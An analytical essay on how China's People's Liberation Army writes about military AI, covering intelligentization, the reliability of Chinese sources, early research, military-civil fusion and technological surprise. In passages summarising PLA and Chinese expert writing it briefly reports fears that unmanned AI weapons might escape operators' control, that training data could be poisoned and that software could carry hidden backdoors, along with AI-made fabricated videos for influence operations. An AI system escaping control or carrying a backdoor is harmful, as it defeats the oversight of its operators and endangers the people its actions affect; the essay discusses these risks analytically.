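# Military AI in China's People's Liberation Army: forward-looking research, technological surprise and human control

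## The Chinese military, its publications and the idea of intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the military of the Chinese Communist Party and, in practice, of China. Since 2016 its officers and scholars have written a great deal about how artificial intelligence (AI) may change war, how early the PLA should study it, how to avoid being surprised by a rival that masters it first, and how much a commander may leave to a machine. They call this development *zhinenghua* (智能化), translated into English as "intelligentization". Their shortest definition of "intelligentized warfare" is war that relies mainly on AI.

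Outsiders know these ideas mostly from published speeches, white papers, textbooks and essays in the army's newspaper. In these texts, an officer recommending a system reads differently from a leader ordering one or a crew operating one. Readers who confuse the three will credit China with weapons that exist only in an essay, or overlook ones that have already flown.

### The party's army and its academies

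The PLA takes its orders from the Communist Party. Its high command, the Central Military Commission (CMC), is a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The CMC has offices for planning, discipline and mobilization, among others, and its official newspaper is *PLA Daily*. The defence ministry, whose spokesmen appear in most news coverage, mainly handles public statements and dealings with foreign militaries.

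Xi's purge of senior officers has cut the commission from seven members to two, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* The one remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, became known for investigating other officers. On 29 October 2026 the party raised him to the Politburo, its leadership body of about two dozen people, according to the Associated Press story *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), published by ABC News.

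Three institutions under the commission produce much of the PLA's writing on AI. The National Defense University, in Beijing, educates officers for senior command and teaches strategy and joint operations. Its staff also advocate reforms, as Yu and Zhang (2024) of its College of Joint Operations did in *Strengthen National Defense Mobilization and Reserve Force Construction*. The university also hosts foreigners, most recently for a seminar on regional security that the defence ministry (国防部 (2026)) scheduled for 2 to 14 December 2026. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's think tank and develops theory and doctrine. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, trains engineers and scientists, and its researchers built the Tianhe supercomputers. Writing from these institutions therefore addresses different questions, such as swarm algorithms in Changsha and command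 in Beijing.

The Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University each publish a textbook called *The Science of Military Strategy*, so a citation of that title is ambiguous without the publisher and year.

### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA writers divide modernization into three stages, which Stokes (2024) explained to a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment, such as armoured vehicles for an infantry unit. Informatization means linking those platforms through networks, so that a vehicle's crew can see on a screen a target that a distant radar has found. Intelligentization means building AI and related technologies, such as big data and quantum computing, into the joint force.

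Chinese state television showed an example of the third stage around the PLA's anniversary on 1 August 2026. According to *建軍99年 習近平推進AI智能軍事體系* in World Journal (世界新聞網), the footage shows a four-legged "machine wolf" carrying rockets in a landing exercise and covering the advance alongside drones, uncrewed boats and troops, while a command system coordinates the group. Such footage does not show how much the machines decided and how much an operator steered them.

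The stages overlap. In 2020 the party leadership set the goal of speeding up all three together by 2027. In March 2026 the military commentator Zhang Junshe told the *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, that the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just started on intelligentization (Guo Yuandan 郭媛丹, 2026, *国防支出首提“智能化”*).

PLA authors disagree about how new the third stage is. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida classifies their positions. Li Minghai of the National Defense University argues that people fight the way they produce. Farmers and craftsmen fought with spears and swords, industrial societies with tanks and aircraft, and information societies with data. In his view, AI is now taking over calculation from the human brain and becoming the dominant means of production, so a new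 kind of war must follow. His argument depends on the claim about AI and production, which is a forecast. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering considers AI part of information technology. He thinks that whether it transforms war as mechanization or nuclear weapons did depends on how the technology develops.

Others see mostly continuity. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Wang Li, at a state-owned defence electronics company, wants to use AI to get more out of the weapons China already has. An officer who believes in continuity will ask for better software on existing ships and guns, while one who believes in a break with earlier warfare has a reason to ask for new kinds of force.

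### How the term became official

In its 2015 defence white paper, the Chinese government described war as moving toward informatization. Xi called for faster "military intelligentization" at the 2017 party congress, and in its 2019 white paper the government wrote that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". The 2019 statement was a forecast about war in general, whereas the 2020 goal gave the PLA a task.

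At the October 2022 party congress, Xi went further and called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA* (Takagi) connects the speech with Xi's aim of a "world-class" military. The navy's newspaper then ran a series explaining "unmanned intelligent combat forces" to sailors. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), an essay in that series, discusses the advantages of such forces. *PLA Daily* was still explaining the phrase in June 2026, when its article *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (解放军报, 2026) presented the building of these forces as a simultaneous overhaul of technology, theory, organization and thinking.

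In March 2026, while presenting the year's defence spending, Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military delegation to the national legislature, listed intelligentization as a spending priority alongside mechanization and informatization, which Guo reports as a first. The party had already included all three in its October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

On 30 July 2026 the Politburo held a study session on military modernization. At these semi-regular meetings an expert lectures the leadership, and the topics can show what it considers important, as CSIS (2026) explains in a note on *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十四次集体学习时强调*, the record of an earlier session. The July lecturer, Sun Zheng, came from the CMC's strategic planning office. Xi then called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on networks, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system",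 according to *Xi Focus* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. The report does not define that system or give a deadline for it, though it mentions 2027 in connection with the goals for the PLA's centenary. Xi also spent much of the speech on party loyalty and corruption, and Reuters put the corruption drive in its headline, *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026).

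In a speech on 22 October, Xi again linked party control of the armed forces with strengthening them through science and technology, Reuters reported in *China's Xi calls for qualitative improvement, measurable growth in economy*. On 6 November the defence ministry confirmed that the GJ-21 stealth drone had taken off from and landed on the amphibious assault ship *Sichuan* for the first time. Later that month the party's publicity department and a CMC department issued a defence education plan for 2026–2030 that includes support for a large AI model, according to *China unveils AI-based defence education plan through 2030*, a UA.News article relaying the *South China Morning Post*.

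### What each kind of source can prove

The table ranks six kinds of source by how much they can tell a reader about policy, strongest first.

| Source | What a reader can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | The leadership's priorities and chosen wording on a given date | Budgets, deadlines, whether units comply |
| Defence white paper | The government's agreed public view of war and of its own forces | Anything it prefers foreign readers not to know |
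| Doctrinal textbook | What an academy teaches its officers | The orders that bind them |
| *PLA Daily* theory article | Which arguments the CMC's newspaper is willing to print | Whether anyone in authority agrees |
| Journal paper | One author's view, or one laboratory's result | Any connection with the PLA's plans |
| Procurement notice | What a particular unit wants to buy | Delivery, performance, the policy behind the purchase |

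For questions about equipment, the ranking of sources nearly reverses. A procurement notice is weak evidence of strategy, but a unit that asks for bids on target-recognition software has a need and probably a budget. Stokes cites a study of 343 PLA equipment contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found AI purchases in seven areas: autonomous vehicles, reconnaissance, maintenance and logistics, information and electronic warfare, simulation and training, command and control, and automated target recognition. These findings are good evidence of what the PLA was trying to acquire, but they do not establish that the products worked or reached the troops.

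The 2020 edition of the National Defense University's textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* is good evidence of what the university wanted senior officers to learn. It cannot substitute for the regulations under which the PLA fights, which are secret. Foreign readers can be tempted to claim too much from such textbooks, as Mayer (2025) does in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* by treating this edition as a decisive turn in PLA doctrine.

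*PLA Daily* theory articles cause the most confusion because they appear in an official newspaper but mostly don't state official positions. In March 2018 the paper published Ren and Jing's argument that intelligentized warfare is the highest stage of informatized warfare. In July it published an article in which Li Shijiang and two co-authors at the National Defense University expected another major military revolution. These views conflict, so they can hardly both have been the CMC's settled view.

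In *军事论坛丨智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, an essay of 17 November 2026, Li Shuwu (李书吾, 2026) argues for using AI to help turn military theory into practice. He proposes a framework that would combine data on strategy, technology and forces and model how war is evolving, a virtual system for playing out future battles, and a mechanism that would keep the body of theory up to date using knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. Li writes of what the work "needs" and what technology "can" do, and he names no unit, supplier, budget or date when he sets out the three proposals. A hurried translator could still misreport the essay as news that the PLA has an AI simulator for future wars. Its publication shows only that the editors found the idea fit to print. A reader would need a plan or an order from somebody with the authority to give one before calling the idea policy, and a named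 unit using the system before calling it fielded.

The GJ-21 flight is a different sort of evidence, because Wang Chuntao (王春涛, 2026), in *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题答记者问*, quotes the ministry's spokesman on a named aircraft, a named ship and an event that had taken place. But the landing is not proof of advanced AI. As Stokes points out, a drone's lack of a crew is little indication of how far it can act by itself.

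Readers need to be most careful about who is writing when they use journal papers. Sun Bolin (孙柏林, 2026), who wrote *强军利器的人工智能技术*, a survey of military AI, sits on the expert committee of a civilian automation society. He quotes Xi on AI in manufacturing, then adds his own claim that the instruction applies equally to military affairs. Anyone who repeats the quotation without Sun's next sentence will wrongly present it as a military order from Xi.

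### Secrecy and translation

Stokes warned in February 2024 that there was little open information about specific AI systems in PLA service. One reason is that a satellite can photograph a new drone on a runway, but not the software that sorts intelligence reports inside a headquarters, so outsiders see least of the AI used in command. The PLA's organization is also hard to follow. Stokes identified the Strategic Support Force as the probable home of most PLA work on AI, and China dissolved that force in April 2024. Observers told CNA for *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many senior posts. This makes it difficult to say who now speaks for AI inside the high command. Outsiders can read some official documents only in summary, including the new defence education plan, whose full text the authorities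 have not released.

Unofficial channels may also be providing less information. At the briefing where he confirmed the GJ-21 landing, the ministry's spokesman described a campaign against military accounts on social media, some of which had posted false information made with AI. The campaign should remove fabrications, but it may also remove genuine photographs and gossip that foreign analysts rely on.

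Summary and translation then distort what does get out, and coverage of the July 2026 study session is a typical example. In the Chinese text of Xinhua's report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (新华社, 2026), Xi's word is 逐步, "gradually", but World Journal opened its story with a call to "speed up" the work. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization* (2026), moved the 2027 date from the centenary goals to the "intelligent military system". Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, wrote that "unmanned technologies" broadly means AI tools, although a remote-controlled drone is unmanned and may have no AI. Xinhua's own English version translates 智能化, "intelligentized", which names a stage of modernization, as "intelligent", which reads as general praise.

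Even careful scholars make mistakes with these terms. In the opening sentence of Iida's English text, the Chinese characters for "intelligentized warfare" follow the words "informatized warfare". Sometimes the Chinese itself is ambiguous. In Xi's 2022 phrase, the noun 力量 can mean "forces", as the translators of the navy series have it, or "capabilities", as in the version that Stokes quotes. An English reader will picture organized units in the first case and a technical ability in the second.

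The most consequential ambiguity is in the term 通用人工智能. Chinese writers use it both for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that handle many different tasks, and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that would match people across the whole range of mental work. The Politburo's April 2023 request for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 can therefore be read as support for an existing industry or as a bid for human-level machines. Mayer writes that the PLA frames AGI as an extension of intelligentization, and cites a Chinese paper, but does not give the Chinese term. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the paper is about existing general-purpose systems or AGI.

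## The case for studying military AI before it is proven

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game in which two players compete to surround territory. Computers had beaten the best chess players years earlier. But Go has far more variations than chess, and intuition can decide a game, so some people had called it humanity's last stronghold of intelligence, according to a 2016 report on the match in the Chinese journal 科技导报.

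PLA scholars soon held a workshop on the match, with participants from the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. The editors of *China Military Science*, a journal of the academy, published a summary, which *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) dates to 2 April 2016. The editors probably convened the workshop too, though Kania credits them only with the summary. The summary's title linked the match to the intelligentization of military command.

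Kania cites the summary as concluding that AI will matter as much in future wars as information technology does in today's, and that the PLA could fall a generation behind the US military if it adapts too slowly. She also reports that influential PLA strategists thought the AlphaGo match had shown that AI could play an integral role in a commander's decisions, because AlphaGo's analysis and strategy were comparable to what war demands. She takes that comparison from a January 2017 article by Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, so it may not have been the workshop's collective view.

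Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao took the comparison further in *PLA Daily* in June 2017, likening the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But Go players can see every stone and play by fixed rules, while a commander has to act on incomplete reports, some of which the enemy has faked.

The PLA was interested in AI before the AlphaGo match. Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University had been writing about intelligentized warfare since at least the early 2000s, and *PLA Daily* published his article on the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution six weeks before the first game. AlphaGo seems to have brought the subject to the attention of more senior people. In August 2016, the CMC's Joint Staff Department wrote of AI's "tremendous potential" in command and planning.

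### Research without a war to learn from

The PLA has usually learned from other countries' wars, but Kania (2017) points out in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that it was learning about AI from a game. Officers who wanted to know more had to do forward-looking research, which means studying a technology's military use before anyone has proven it in war.

Forward-looking research on drone swarms differs from forecasting their use, developing them and deploying them. An author who writes that swarms will dominate battlefields by 2040 is forecasting. An officer does forward-looking research when she works out how a commander would use a swarm or defend against one, what data and training units would need, and which exercise results would count against the idea. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology are already developing swarms. Chinese state television reported in January 2026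 that they were testing swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*). Deployment comes when a unit has the drones and crews who can fight with them.

A good reason to study swarms may not justify buying them, and PLA authors who argue for AI don't always say whether they are recommending research or procurement.

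### The argument and its premises

Several PLA authors have each argued for part of the case for early study. Put together, it runs like this:

1. New technology changes the form of war.
2. AI is a technology of this kind.
3. Armies that design the next form of war beat armies that respond to it.
4. Because the field is new, China can gain ground on the United States.
5. So the PLA should study military AI now, before a war has shown what it can do.

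PLA officers have long believed that technology changes war, and they say that "technology determines tactics". Kania thinks this tradition could make them more willing to experiment with AI and develop new theories around it. They are also motivated by the PLA's failure to keep pace when information technology changed warfare.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, argued that AI is such a technology in views published by *PLA Daily* on 7 March 2017. He said that the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution". He expected AI to bring about a profound military revolution by changing how armies fight, their equipment and how they generate combat power. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. The commission promotes military innovation, so Liu had a professional reason to expect a lot from new technology.

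The premise about designing war comes from a *PLA Daily* slogan that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, considers it the best summary of the PLA's vision for AI. Designing a war here means planning in advance a way of fighting that exploits the enemy's weaknesses and one's own strengths, forcing the enemy to fight by unfamiliar rules.

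Liu also argued that China could gain ground by 弯道超车, "overtaking on the curve". The expression compares military competition to a car race, in which a driver who is too slow to pass on a straight road can take the inside line on a bend. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes Liu calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" of this kind. Other Chinese theorists write of "leapfrog development", according to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*. The idea is that the United States leads in older kinds of weapon, where China would have to go through the same long development, but has no decisive lead in AI.

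PLA writers have become more ambitious. Participants in the 2016 workshop feared that a gap would open between the two militaries and leave China behind. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote of "creating a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries, in China's favour.

### Military-civil fusion

Liu's hope of overtaking depends heavily on private companies, because they do much of the leading work in AI. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion (军民融合), companies, universities, the defence industry and the PLA are meant to share research and facilities, so that civilian advances reach the armed forces and military advances help the economy.

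The party set up a commission for military-civil fusion in early 2017, headed by Xi. That July the government published a national plan to make China the world's "premier global AI innovation center" by 2030. The planners wanted to use military-civil fusion to apply AI to command, military simulation and defence equipment.

Kania found working examples even then. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had been licensed to do business with the PLA since 2014 and was working with it on voice recognition, which could help intelligence officers process recordings. A PLA command bordering North Korea had used a private company's translation software. People also moved between the two sides. Li Deyi chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and was affiliated with Tsinghua University while serving as a PLA major general. His work on self-driving cars had obvious military uses.

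There were also obstacles. The PLA tended to buy from the established defence industry, and private companies had trouble meeting military standards. Liu himself warned about duplicated work and the lack of common standards. Some companies may not have wanted the business. Some software is also hard to transfer to military use. A program that translates Korean works much the same in a military office as in a civilian one, whereas software that recognizes camouflaged tanks has to be trained on military images, which an internet company is unlikely to have.

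Later research suggests a similar division. Wang and colleagues expect China's commercial self-driving vehicles, drones and automated warehouses to help the PLA mainly in logistics, where soldiers and companies do similar work. Military-civil fusion therefore gives China a good chance of catching up in supply and transport, but a weaker one in tasks that only armies perform.

### What *PLA Daily* published in 2023

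Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, wanted to know whether the PLA was betting on AI because it had overlooked the technology's weaknesses. He went through all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132, or more than a third, referred to intelligentization. He counted the articles on the four main uses of AI that their writers proposed.

| Use of AI | Articles | What the authors hoped for |
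|---|---|---|
| Military decisionmaking | 40 | Faster decisions, predictions of how a chosen action will turn out, help with drafting and testing plans |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Surprise attacks, long operations in deep water or at high altitude, groups of simple machines that act together |
| Cognitive domain operations (influencing what people think and feel) | 14 | Messages and fabricated videos for particular audiences, in the manner of online advertising |
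| Situational awareness | 10 | Sorting the flood of data from satellites, radars and the internet |

These counts add up to 91, so at least 41 of the articles fall outside the four uses. Some authors wrote about training, logistics or weapons development. They hoped, for instance, that AI could predict which supplies a dispersed force would need and plan the deliveries.

The evidence in these papers was often thin. One argument about command, part of a scheme for handing planning to AI in three phases, was that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders because it had scored higher than 90 percent of people taking the US bar exam. But the bar exam tests knowledge of law under fixed conditions, with no opponent trying to mislead the candidate.

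Takagi covered a single year, so he cannot show whether interest was rising. He also writes that intelligentization was absent from the 2017 party congress, although Xi called for it there. Neither point affects his counts.

The authors warned at length that unmanned weapons might escape their operators' control, that biased training data could make a system malfunction, and that machines raised the risk of an unintended first strike. They also warned that operations could move faster than political leaders could decide, causing a crisis to escalate out of control. Some feared more frequent wars and breaches of the laws of war, including the indiscriminate killing of civilians.

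They also had technical doubts. Reconnaissance reports and intercepted messages lack the labels that many learning programs need, and enemy deception mixes false data with true. They pointed out that ChatGPT predicts likely words, cannot update itself in real time and answers at random on military subjects its training did not cover. An enemy might also corrupt the training data. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well and is betting on AI anyway.

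The authors gave scale as one reason for betting on AI. They argued that with enough data and a large enough model, growth in quantity may produce a change in quality, and they offered ChatGPT's humanlike answers as evidence. Officers should therefore consider what AI may become, and not dismiss it because of what it cannot do yet. This is a fair reason to keep studying a system that performs badly today, but a dangerous reason to field it, because an enthusiast could use the same argument to explain away any failed test.

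Another reason was that a new form of war might make many problems of conventional war disappear. In the early twentieth century, the story goes, London had 300,000 horses, and their manure piled up along the streets. Nobody solved the problem, but it stopped mattering when cars replaced the horses.

AI could remove some of these problems. A crewless aircraft, for example, has no tired pilot. But several of the listed dangers come from AI itself, including weapons that escape control and systems that learn from false data. More AI will not remove these, just as more cars did not remove car accidents. No one can tell in advance which of the other problems will disappear as the manure did, so the story is a poor reason to ignore any of them.

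### Bombers, tanks and Soviet theory

Takagi compares enthusiasm for AI with the air-power theory of the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet. In the 1920s Douhet and his followers argued that aircraft could win a war by themselves, because bombing would terrify civilians and break a country's will. Takagi writes that no country surrendered solely because of strategic bombing in the Second World War. Defenders had also developed radar and anti-aircraft guns.

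Douhet was right that aircraft would change war, but he wrongly assumed that one technology could decide it while the enemy failed to adapt. A PLA author can therefore accept the first two premises and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. If China builds fast, AI-guided swarms, its opponents will work on ways to jam, deceive or shoot them down.

Takagi also gives an example on the other side, German tank theory. German officers developed the ideas behind blitzkrieg in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive. In 1940 France had more and better tanks than Germany, but used them to support infantry. German armoured divisions broke through the Ardennes Forest, and France fell quickly. This is the best historical case for the premise about designing war, because Germany had the better theory and won despite its inferior tanks.

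Still, Douhet's followers were also designing a new form of war, and we know only in hindsight which theory was sound. A planner in 1925 had two bold theories about immature machines and no war that could show which was right. Citing only the theory that succeeded would make early theory look much more reliable than it was.

Kania notes that Soviet thinkers were the first to see how information technology could transform war, and that they devised the concept of the "reconnaissance-strike complex". But the United States had the advantage in technology, and being first with the theory did not make up for that. Kania believes that China is better placed because it has both the ideas and the technological base, though this depends on how good that base is.

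### What Chinese experts say is missing

Bresnick looked for the answer in 130 Chinese-language journal articles on AI and future war from 2020 to 2022. He concentrated on the 59 whose authors discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had authors with different affiliations or none he could identify.

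Many of these experts agreed with Liu that AI offers China a chance to catch up or overtake. Most of those Bresnick analysed also thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers from a Tsinghua laboratory wrote that military intelligence, meaning the use of AI in the armed forces, was "still in its infancy" in China compared with other military powers. Bresnick suspects they were exaggerating.

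Data was a particular worry. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it, so other units could not use it to train their systems. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it lacks recent combat data. Exercises and simulations can supply data instead, but exercises are less intense than combat, and simulations are slow and expensive. A system trained on either might behave differently in a real battle.

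The experts also doubted whether people could trust the systems. Commanders may ignore a program's good advice if they cannot see why it recommends an attack, or follow its bad advice if they rely on it too much. Enemies could break into networks and tamper with data or algorithms. An official of China's sensor industry association thought Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, and other authors complained that military communications could not carry enough data quickly. They also worried about weak standards and testing.

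Their remedies included programs that learn from small samples, better use of human knowledge, and contracts with commercial data firms, which would use military-civil fusion to ease the shortage of data.

Bresnick acknowledges that some authors had no access to secret work and that censorship may have removed the sharpest complaints. When an author only recommended an improvement, Bresnick counted it as a sign of a shortcoming, because openly criticizing the PLA can have professional consequences. That is reasonable in China, but it could exaggerate the weaknesses, since engineers also recommend improvements to things that already work. The articles are also old for AI research. Better models may since have reduced some of the technical problems, though they cannot provide records from a war China has not fought.

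These findings make overtaking on the curve less likely, because a new technology does not give all sides an equal start if it depends on data that only one side has. They also strengthen the case for starting early. Digitizing records, agreeing on standards and building rigorous tests take years, and the PLA would benefit from much of that work even if AI proved less useful than hoped.

### From theory to engineering

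Wang and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, covered a more recent period by reviewing more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. They also drew on officers' public statements and media reports.

Much of this writing was about the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Researchers worked on recognizing ships and aircraft, tracking them, guiding missiles and predicting an enemy drone's next move. They also studied how to combine information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, coordinate groups of machines and keep data flowing despite enemy interference. Two authors from an air defence brigade imagined a system that receives a list of targets, compares the available weapons and assigns the strikes itself.

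Logistics was the other main theme. Army, navy and air force units reported using AI to manage warehouses, and researchers wanted it to predict when equipment would fail. Tang Xueqin and two co-authors at the logistics force's engineering university suggested that humanoid robots carrying 3D printers could make parts and repair weapons on the battlefield. But they listed energy supply, control of the robots' movement and unreliable algorithms as unsolved problems.

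The journals show that the PLA's interest in AI goes well beyond slogans. Researchers are working on specific technical problems, but the journals do not show that troops have the results. Wang and colleagues warn that academic writing may differ from what units do, and describe swarms as under active development but not yet mature. They also doubt that the AI of late 2025 could handle complex tactical decisions, although it was well suited to identifying targets.

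PLA authors still complained about scarce data and inadequate algorithms. Takagi and Bresnick found similar complaints in earlier years and in partly different publications, so the data problem is one of the best-supported findings about Chinese military AI. The newer articles also warned about commanders' poor understanding of AI, hidden "backdoors" in software, and "information cocoons", in which a system narrows what a decisionmaker sees.

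The studies disagree about wider dangers. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation, loss of control over AI, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and suggest that these may be blind spots. But the newspaper writers Takagi studied worried about escalation and loss of control, as did many of the experts Bresnick studied. The choice of publications may explain much of the difference, since an engineer writing about radar signals has less reason to discuss how wars start than a theorist writing in *PLA Daily*. The newer study, by Wang and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that the PLA as a whole has overlooked these risks.

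### Is early study cheap?

Supporters of early study can reply that it requires few resources, so the PLA would lose little if AI disappointed. A workshop takes a few days of officers' time, whereas a fleet of autonomous ships could tie up money for decades. If AI does transform war, an army that ignored it will have to catch up with a prepared opponent. On this reasoning, early study is worthwhile if the PLA thinks Liu's prediction of a military revolution might be right.

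This is a strong reply, and it supports the conclusion even if China never overtakes anyone. But it justifies only studying military AI, not buying a system based on theory alone or letting a system choose targets.

Studying unproven AI also costs little only as long as the PLA can drop ideas that fail. Kania warned in 2017 that the leadership's interest in intelligentization might lead the services to use it in their competition for resources. A service that had won money for AI this way would be reluctant to report that the AI did not work. Sceptics can publish criticism of the general enthusiasm for AI. In September 2017 Li Renbo and Huang Jin argued on the PLA's news website that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should choose applications according to real needs. An officer would find it harder to report that an AI planner favoured by his own superiors lost an exercise,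 and if he keeps quiet, the PLA may not discover the failure until it has bought the system.

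## Technological surprise and what it justifies

An officer who doubts that China can overtake the United States in AI may still want the PLA to study the technology, because the Americans might field something the PLA has never considered. Chinese writers have expressed versions of this worry since 2016, and the government included one in its 2019 defence white paper. The fear is reasonable, but people can use it to argue for anything from a small research budget to the hurried purchase of weapons. The word "surprise" also covers several dangers that call for different precautions.

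### What counts as a technological surprise

Technological surprise is harm that a country suffers because a rival fields a working capability that the country did not expect or prepare for. Sometimes only the date is unexpected. The US government knew that a Soviet atomic bomb was possible but had counted on having more time. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came at least five years earlier than US intelligence had estimated, according to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution.

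A new weapon surprises a country if its leaders did not expect it, but the damage it does depends largely on how well they prepared. An army with spare radios and practised backup procedures may survive an attack on its networks even if nobody foresaw the method.

Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic technological surprise more broadly, as any unexpected development in technology that overturns basic planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and requires a major response. This can include the slow social effects of an invention such as the printing press, and it does not have to involve an enemy. The definition suits a government thinking about a whole society, but a PLA planner wants to know what technology a rival might field.

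A surprise attack is unexpected in its time, place or scale, and the attacker may use familiar weapons. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, US analysts in Vietnam saw evidence of a communist buildup but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. The Soviet atomic test of 1949, by contrast, was a technological surprise without any attack.

A known gap in capability differs from technological surprise because the weaker side can see that it is behind, though it may still lose a war. Closing the gap takes money, engineers and time, whereas a country worried about surprise needs intelligence and broad research.

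An army can also know a technology well and still not foresee how an enemy will use it. Homemade bombs had existed for centuries when insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan used them so effectively that the US military had to develop expensive new countermeasures. In the war in Ukraine, soldiers have used hobby drones, designed for aerial photography, to spot targets for artillery and drop grenades. China could surprise an enemy in this way too. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), by two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, suggests that the PLA could make up for delays in military AI by combining existing equipment in new tactics.

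Real cases can fit more than one description. The Soviet missiles that US leaders discovered in Cuba in 1962 were a known type, but their location was unexpected and put the continental United States within their range.

### 技术突袭 and the generation gap

Chinese officials call technological surprise 技术突袭 (*jishu tuxi*), which combines the word for technology with 突袭, a sudden attack or raid. The State Council Information Office used the term in its 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*: "军事安全面临技术突袭和技术代差被拉大的风险". The official English version refers to "risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap". Kania translated 技术突袭 as "technology surprise attacks" in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. Her translation is closer to the Chinese, but an English reader could mistake it for a reference to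 air raids.

The second term, 技术代差, means a gap of a whole generation in technology, as between an army with networked vehicles and one without them. The drafters listed the two risks side by side, so they evidently considered them separate. They also acknowledged a known gap, stating that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". AI and the US pursuit of "absolute military superiority" both appear shortly before the warning, but the warning mentions neither. The drafters were presumably thinking partly of American AI, though they did not write that.

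Worry about the gap was older and was already present at the 2016 AlphaGo workshop. In a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS, Kania noted that the PLA measured itself against the United States as its 强敌, or "powerful adversary". The PLA also saw itself as close to catching up in AI. Kania noted in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* that the PLA's early ideas drew in part on its close study of American plans, particularly the Third Offset, a Pentagon initiative to keep the US military ahead through new technology. Chinese officers were therefore reacting partly to what the Americans said they would build, which is an unreliable guide to what they would actually have.

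Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), civilian scholars at Shanghai International Studies University, expect US military AI to push other states to respond and to sharpen rivalry among the great powers. They advise China to follow the changes closely and prepare. Chai and Hsieh, writing from Taiwan, think intelligentization has given China a "window of opportunity" to narrow the generational gap (代差), but do not expect it to reverse the American lead in the short term, partly because of US restrictions on technology.

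### Rong and Hu on artificial general intelligence

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* devoted a full page to AGI带来的战争思考, or *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article about a technology that nobody had yet developed. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both belonged to the College of Joint Operations at the National Defense University. Hu had been a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The translator of the English version, posted on the forum LessWrong, used AI and then edited the result.

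The article at first avoids the usual ambiguity of 通用人工智能. Rong and Hu write out the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI", which the editor's introduction describes as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But later they call large language models "a representative form of AGI", so in places they treat the behaviour of existing chatbots as evidence about a far more capable machine.

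Rong and Hu start with the sceptics' view that AI is only 赋能, an "enabling" technology that improves existing weapons. Sceptics can point to cyberweapons, which raised high hopes in many countries but turned out to be somewhat overrated. Rong and Hu reply that AGI would react faster and know more than any human and, more importantly, would speed up science itself. This last claim matters most for technological surprise, because if a rival's research suddenly accelerated, its weapons could arrive well before analysts expected from past progress. But Rong and Hu offer no support for the claim that AGI would have this effect, and they give no date for it.

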